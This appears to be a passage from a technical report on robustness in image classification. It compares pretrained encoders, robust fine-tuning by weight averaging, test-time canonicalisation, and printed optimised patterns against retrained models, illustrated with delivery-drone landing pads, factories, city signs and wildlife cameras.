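In the table above, the large MetaCLIP encoder without viewpoint tuning matched the large OpenCLIP encoder with it (62.7% against 62.3%). OpenAI's original CLIP of the same size scored 48.0%. Better pretraining thus raised accuracy as much as a method designed for viewpoints. OpenCLIP was trained on about 2 billion images and MetaCLIP on 2.5 billion, so the number of images explains little of the difference between them, and the choice of images probably mattered more. MetaCLIP was also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so part of the gain reflects a better model in general.

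This fits Taori and colleagues' earlier comparison of 204 ImageNet models, in which most robustness methods gave no benefit on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. This benefit extends to rotated images. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025), random rotation cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 73.3% to 49.0%, but a CLIP model's only from 77.1% to 67.0%.

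Some recent encoders have reduced the viewpoint problem further. In the earlier test of frozen features, DINOv3 was the most robust to new angles and TIPS the least, so the firm should compare encoders on its own pads before choosing one.

Backgrounds can still cause errors. Roder and Schweighofer gave their bird test to three general models without training them on it. On the worst combination of bird and background, CLIP scored 31.5%, SAM 3 (2025) scored 38.0% and Qwen3-VL (2025) scored 70.6%. Qwen3-VL had instructions to ignore the background and did much worse without them. CLIP and SAM 3 got only 60% and 64% of all the birds right, so they may also have had trouble telling water birds from land birds. On dogs in varied scenery, CLIP's worst-case scores were 80% to 92%. Pretraining therefore seems most reliable for common objects with familiar names, which may not include a customer's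 unusual pad.

### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

Adapting an encoder to one task can make it less robust to distribution shift. CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet fell after it was fitted to ImageNet, and Omniview-Tuning lowered the small OpenCLIP encoder's accuracy on art and other renditions of objects from 61.0% to 50.3%. Omniview-Tuning trained fewer than 5% of the weights, so freezing most of a network does not guarantee that it keeps its other abilities.

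Weight averaging is a simple remedy. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, combined the encoder's weights before and after fine-tuning:

W = (1 − α) · W₀ + α · W₁

W₀ holds the original weights and W₁ the fine-tuned ones. If a weight was 0.8 before fine-tuning and 0.2 after, setting α = 0.5 gives their average, 0.5. In a linear classifier, averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the two models' scores. A deep network isn't linear, but the averaged network often works well because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually stays near them. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, the method improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier ways of fine-tuning, and accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 1.6 points. The result is a single network, so it runs as fast as the original.

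The firm can fine-tune on its own photographs, build versions with α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and test each on pictures taken in fog and from low angles. These pictures should be separate from those used in the final test. If the firm has added a new output layer, the original encoder has no matching weights for that layer, so the firm can average only the encoder weights and then refit the output layer.

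### Adjusting the picture before classification

Canonicalisation leaves the model unchanged and looks for a more familiar version of each picture. The method of Singhal and colleagues, called FoCal, makes many altered versions of the input, ranks them by how typical they look and gives the best one to the classifier. The ranking uses an energy, which is lower for more typical pictures:

E = γ₁ · E_CLIP + γ₂ · E_diffusion

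The first term is the average of CLIP's class scores minus half the highest score, so it falls when one class stands out. For example, it is about 0.02 for scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.10 for three scores of 0.2. The second term measures how well a diffusion model predicts noise added to the picture, which is easier for typical pictures. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the terms, and some of the tests used only the first term.

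The software adjusts colour and contrast directly in the picture. To change the viewpoint, a generator called TRELLIS builds a 3D model from that single picture, and the software renders the model from up to 60 directions.

| Change in the input | Gain in accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects, hardest viewpoints | 50 points | 13.3 s |
| Colour shift | 9.9 points | 5.2 s |
| Contrast shift | 4.1 points | 1.2 s |
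| Rotation within the picture (CLIP on ImageNet) | 6.9 points | 0.5 s |

The gains for colour and contrast are averages, and for the largest shifts they reached 15 points for colour and 12 for contrast. In a day-and-night test, the ranking placed the daytime version of a street above the night-time version 91% of the time, but the team didn't measure whether this improved recognition.

On real objects from CO3D, searching for the most typical view raised accuracy from 5.7% to 49.5%. But the team had picked frames in which the classifier gave the right class a probability below 30%, so almost any change to the picture was likely to help. Rotating the frame at random raised accuracy to 38.8%, and always using one fixed view of the generated 3D model raised it to 45.9%, so the search added only 3.6 points over a fixed view.

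Adjusting a picture that needs no correction can also reduce accuracy. On upright ImageNet photographs, the method lowered CLIP's accuracy from 77.1% to 75.2% and ResNet-50's from 73.3% to 64.4%. Singhal and colleagues suggest running it only on pictures that look unusual. The user also has to know which kind of change to look for. Because TRELLIS only estimates what the unseen side of an object looks like, it isn't suitable for inspecting the back of a part in a factory.

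The full viewpoint search is currently too slow for a landing, because a drone descending at 2 metres per second would drop about 27 metres in the 13.3 seconds the search takes. Faster hardware would help, but a flat pad allows a much simpler correction. The drone's sensors already measure the camera's tilt, so its software can use a homography to turn each picture of the roof into an approximate overhead view, without a search or generated surfaces. The correction can't restore detail missing from a low-angle picture, so the firm should test it at the greatest distance and lowest angle it expects.

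## Comparing and combining object design with changes to the model

The delivery firm could print an optimised pattern on pads it owns, retrain its detector, or do both. Published results don't show which option is best. On the ImageNet-C corruptions, Salman and colleagues raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 points with patches covering 5% of each image. AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the same corruptions by roughly 10 points, a figure converted from its error score. These gains aren't directly comparable because each patched image contained a pattern made for its correct class, while the model trained with AugMix had to classify photographs with no added pattern.

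The extra information is legitimate if the firm can print on its pads, but the first gain measures how much a label-specific marking helps a fixed model, while the second measures how much improved training helps with unmarked objects. Salman and colleagues accept this limit on the comparison and write that the only truly comparable baselines for their patches are methods that leave the model unchanged.

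### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should be tested on the same pads, with the same camera positions, light and fog. They should also start from the same trained model and use similar amounts of photography, computing and tuning. Wang and colleagues matched methods in a similar way when they compared their defensive patches with ordinary ones. Their method draws on four networks, so they ran one comparison in which both patch methods used a single network and another in which both used all four.

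False detections should be compared separately. Printing a pattern on the pads can't change a fixed model's output on pictures of empty roofs, because the pattern isn't in them, but retraining can change that output for better or worse. A detector that reports a pad on every roof would find every real pad, so the tester should first adjust each system's confidence threshold until it raises, say, one false alarm per 100 empty roofs. The tester can then compare the share of real pads each system finds. A pattern that raises the detector's confidence in real pads can also reduce false alarms indirectly, by allowing a higher threshold. The comparison should also include the earlier tests of the pattern on a blank board and on other objects, since only the printed design can cause false detections of that kind.

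Retraining should also be tested with a better surface. A fair comparison sets an optimised pattern on a fixed model against a detector trained on plain bright yellow pads. If the detector performs as well, the firm doesn't need gradients to design its pads.

### A two-by-two experiment

The basic experiment has four combinations:

| | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pad | Current system | Benefit of retraining alone |
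| Optimised pad | Benefit of the pattern alone | Both together |

"Robust model" here means whichever retrained or replacement model the firm is considering. The pattern in the last cell should be optimised for that model. Using a pattern made for the ordinary model would measure how well the pattern transfers between models, and could make the combination look worse than it is. The tester therefore needs a plain pad, a pad designed for the ordinary model and a pad designed for the robust one.

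Running both models on photographs of all three surfaces gives six results. The two extra results show what would happen if the firm updated its model before replacing its prints, or the other way round. A plain sticker of the same size, as in the earlier trial protocol, is a useful fourth surface.

### Telling additive gains from overlapping ones

Suppose the current system finds the pad in 60% of foggy photographs. Adding only the pattern raises this to 80%, and using only the robust model raises it to 75%. The table shows four possible results of doing both. All these numbers are invented.

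| Both together | Interaction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | The gains of 20 and 15 points add up |
| 87.5% | −7.5 | Each method removes its usual share of the remaining errors |
| 80% | −15 | Retraining adds nothing once the pad has a pattern |
| 70% | −25 | The methods interfere with each other |

The interaction is:

I = s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀

Here s₀₀ is the current success rate, s₁₀ the rate with the pattern alone, s₀₁ the rate with the robust model alone and s₁₁ the rate with both.

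Adding the gains is a poor standard when success rates are high. If the pattern alone reached 90% and the robust model alone 85%, the sum of the gains would take the combination to 115%. Multiplying the fractions of errors that remain avoids this. In the example, the pattern cuts errors from 40% to 20%, leaving 1/2 of them, and the robust model cuts them to 25%, leaving 5/8. If each had the same proportional effect with or without the other, the combination would have an error rate of 40% × 1/2 × 5/8 = 12.5%, as in the second row. A success rate well below 87.5% would mean that the two methods mostly fix the same photographs.

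An interaction is harder to measure than a single gain because it combines the uncertainty of four results. With 1,000 independent photographs in each cell, the standard error of the interaction in the second row is about 2.6 points. With 100 photographs, it is about 8 points, which is too large to distinguish the first three rows reliably.

If the firm has already printed the pattern, it can decide whether to retrain the model by comparing the cost with the gain, which would be 7.5 points in the second row and nothing in the third.

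### Patterns added to robust models

The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that defensive patches can still substantially improve accuracy after adversarial training. They adversarially trained the same four kinds of network as in their main experiment, then tested them on CIFAR-10 images with and without the patches. The patches raised accuracy by 29.32 points on corrupted images and by 23.03 points under adversarial noise, which in their tests meant attack patches and simulated laser beams.

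It is less clear whether combining a patch with adversarial training beats using a patch on an ordinary network. In the main experiment, patches raised the four ordinary networks' average accuracy on corrupted images from 52.0% to 84.4%. The adversarially trained networks gained 29.32 points, so they would need to start above 55.1% to finish ahead, but Wang and colleagues show those starting accuracies only in a chart. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison by Hendrycks and colleagues, which used different networks, adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images by only 1.8 points, less than the 3.1 needed here. On this evidence, the combination may do little better than the patch alone in fog or blur. The case for it is stronger where deliberate attacks are likely.

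Salman and colleagues list adversarially robust versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 among the networks for their corruption tests, and their code includes a setting for adversarial training. But neither the paper nor the code's instructions report how well patches worked on the robust networks. The paper does suggest that extra augmentation during training could make a model and its matching object more robust together.

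*RED*, the project that redesigned road signs, gives each sign a background of coloured squares and optimises the colours together with the classifier. Its defence hides most of the image, classifies the small part that remains, repeats this for other parts and takes a majority vote. An attacker's patch can then affect only some of the votes. The table shows accuracy on two sets of signs, LISA (American) and GTSRB (German), with and without an attack patch covering 10% of the image.

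| Signs and classifier | LISA, clean | LISA, attacked | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs, no defence | 99% | 5% | 99% | 15% |
| Ordinary signs, with defence | 82% | 75% | 84% | 91% |
| Redesigned signs, with defence | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

On ordinary signs, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 15 to 17 points, because a small part of a sign often doesn't show what the sign means. Redesigning the signs removed this loss. When the classifier was given only 13% of a LISA sign, its accuracy was 50% with the ordinary design and 96% with a 3 × 3 grid of colours. The redesign made the change to the model practical, which testing either change alone would not have shown.

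The fourth combination, redesigned signs without the defence, is missing, so the results don't show how much the signs would help on their own. The scores for attacked and clean signs probably come from different images, since the defence scored higher on attacked German signs than on clean ones. An attack patch is also a different problem from fog or a low camera angle.

### Whether a less sensitive model leaves less to exploit

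Robust training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, so it might also reduce what a designer can gain.

The four-pixel classifier shows how this could happen. The ordinary version has weights of 4, −3, −2 and 1 and subtracts 0.7. Suppose a less sensitive version has weights of 1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −1.5 and subtracts 1.2. Both give the plain pad a score of 0.3. Changing every pixel by 0.1 can move the ordinary version's score by 1.0 but the less sensitive version's by only 0.6. The table gives the results when the designer may use the full range from black (0) to white (1).

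| Surface | Pixel values | Ordinary classifier | Less sensitive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3 | 57% | 57% |
| Designed for the ordinary classifier | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 99% | 23% |
| Designed for the less sensitive classifier | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 79% | 86% |

The designer gains less from the less sensitive classifier, but the resulting pattern is a bolder version of the pad's own marking, and it helps both classifiers. The weights were chosen to show that this is possible, and experiments are needed to find out whether real networks behave this way.

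A pattern will probably keep much of its effect on a robust network, because robust training usually protects against small changes and a printed pattern is a large one. The robust networks that Salman and colleagues list were trained to resist changes of total size 3, where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A 50 × 50 patch that changes each of its 7,500 values by 0.3 has a size of about 26. Brown and colleagues warned in 2017 that defences against small changes might not stop attacks that use a patch.

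Patterns optimised on robust models also look different. In *Exploring Visual Prompting*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted an ImageNet model to new image datasets by optimising one pattern per dataset, shared by all its classes. Patterns from ordinary models looked like random noise, while those from adversarially trained models contained distinct shapes, textures and sometimes recognisable objects. Patterns with distinct shapes might be more acceptable on a sign or a jacket, and larger shapes should remain clearer than fine noise when printed or seen from a distance.

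On GTSRB road signs, a ResNet-50 with a pattern reached 53.94% accuracy after ordinary training but only 17.64% after adversarial training. Under a simple one-step attack, the adversarially trained model kept 74% of its correct answers, so its accuracy was about 13%. Li and colleagues were adapting a frozen model to a new task, which is harder than improving its accuracy on a class it was already trained to recognise. Their results are therefore better evidence about how the patterns look than about how much a pattern would improve recognition of a landing pad.

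If robust models respond to features that people also recognise, patterns optimised on them might transfer better to unknown models. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) supports the premise, finding that robust fine-tuning brought the CLIP and DINO encoders closer to human judgements of which images look alike. Whether the patterns transfer better remains untested. Li and colleagues' experiments used each pattern on the model that produced it, and the transfer tests in earlier sections mostly used ordinary networks. A designer could test this in a small experiment by optimising one pattern on an ordinary ResNet-50 and another on a robust one, then running both on the same held-out models.

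Large pretrained encoders still have the sensitivity that patterns depend on. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that even the most advanced encoders tend to change their predictions after small perturbations, and that CLIP's features respond to changes people can't see. This suggests that patterns could still help such models, but class-specific patterns on real objects appear not to have been tested with the newest encoders. These encoders also make fewer errors on plain objects, so even a very effective pattern would have fewer to correct.

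### Comparing the costs

| Cost | Optimised pattern | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Gradients of the model, or good substitutes | The right to change and redeploy the model |
| Main expense | Printing and fitting on every object | Training images, labelling and computing |
| Upkeep | Cleaning and replacing worn prints | Monitoring for new conditions |
| After a model update | Repeat the tests, and perhaps redesign and reprint | Repeat the training and tests |

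Adding objects raises the cost of a pattern but not the cost of retraining, which grows with the number of models. As an invented example, suppose designing a pattern costs €5,000, printing and fitting it costs €100 per pad, and retraining the detector costs €20,000. The pattern would cost €10,000 for 50 pads and €35,000 for 300, and would cost the same as retraining at 150. This break-even point stays the same if a model update forces the firm to repeat whichever method it chose, but falls if prints wear out between updates.

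Adversarial training requires more computation even if the model stays frozen. When Li and colleagues applied it to the pattern alone, each pass through the data took about six times as long. The share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack rose from 34% to 53% on pictures of flowers but didn't improve on pictures of pets.

Some model updates are more likely than others to make a printed pattern less effective. *PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors to resist attack patches and textures. This training teaches a detector to give the right answer whatever pattern an attacker adds, so it might also make the detector respond less to a helpful one. The usual recheck of the patterned pads is therefore essential after such an update, even if the new detector scores better on plain pads.

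### A factory, a city and a wildlife camera

A factory that makes its own parts and trains its own model can run the whole two-by-two experiment. It should probably start with the model, because one round of training covers every part and adds nothing to the cost of each. Marking a million parts a year at two cents each costs €20,000 annually. Patterns make more sense for the few parts that still cause errors, or for reusable trays and fixtures. The factory can also train the model and the pattern together, as *RED* did, but the training images should include unmarked parts. Otherwise the model may depend on the pattern and fail when a part arrives with its marked side down. If the model also inspects surfaces for cracks, the pattern should stay off those surfaces.

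A city controls its signs but not the models in passing cars. It has no access to those models' gradients, and a pattern optimised on public models could make some cars worse at recognising the signs. Training signs and classifiers together would require every car company to take part, and cars would have to recognise both old and new signs for years. The city would do better to keep its signs standard, clean and well lit, and to give car companies photographs of them in local weather to use in training. Salman and colleagues imagine someone in a remote area slightly modifying unusual local signs so that autonomous vehicles recognise them better. Here too, a change that helps one system could hurt another, so the resident would need to test it on several.

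A biologist with a wildlife camera can use only the options in the top row of the table. *RED* lists wild animals among the things that may be impossible to redesign. An ear tag could help the model recognise a few known deer, but it wouldn't help count the rest. Each camera films the same background for months, so a model can easily learn to associate a species with a particular clearing. Background swapping addresses that problem directly, and photographs from more sites would help too. The biologist should test the model on images from cameras that supplied none of its training data, and include plenty of frames with no animal, because wind-blown branches may trigger the camera far more often than deer do.
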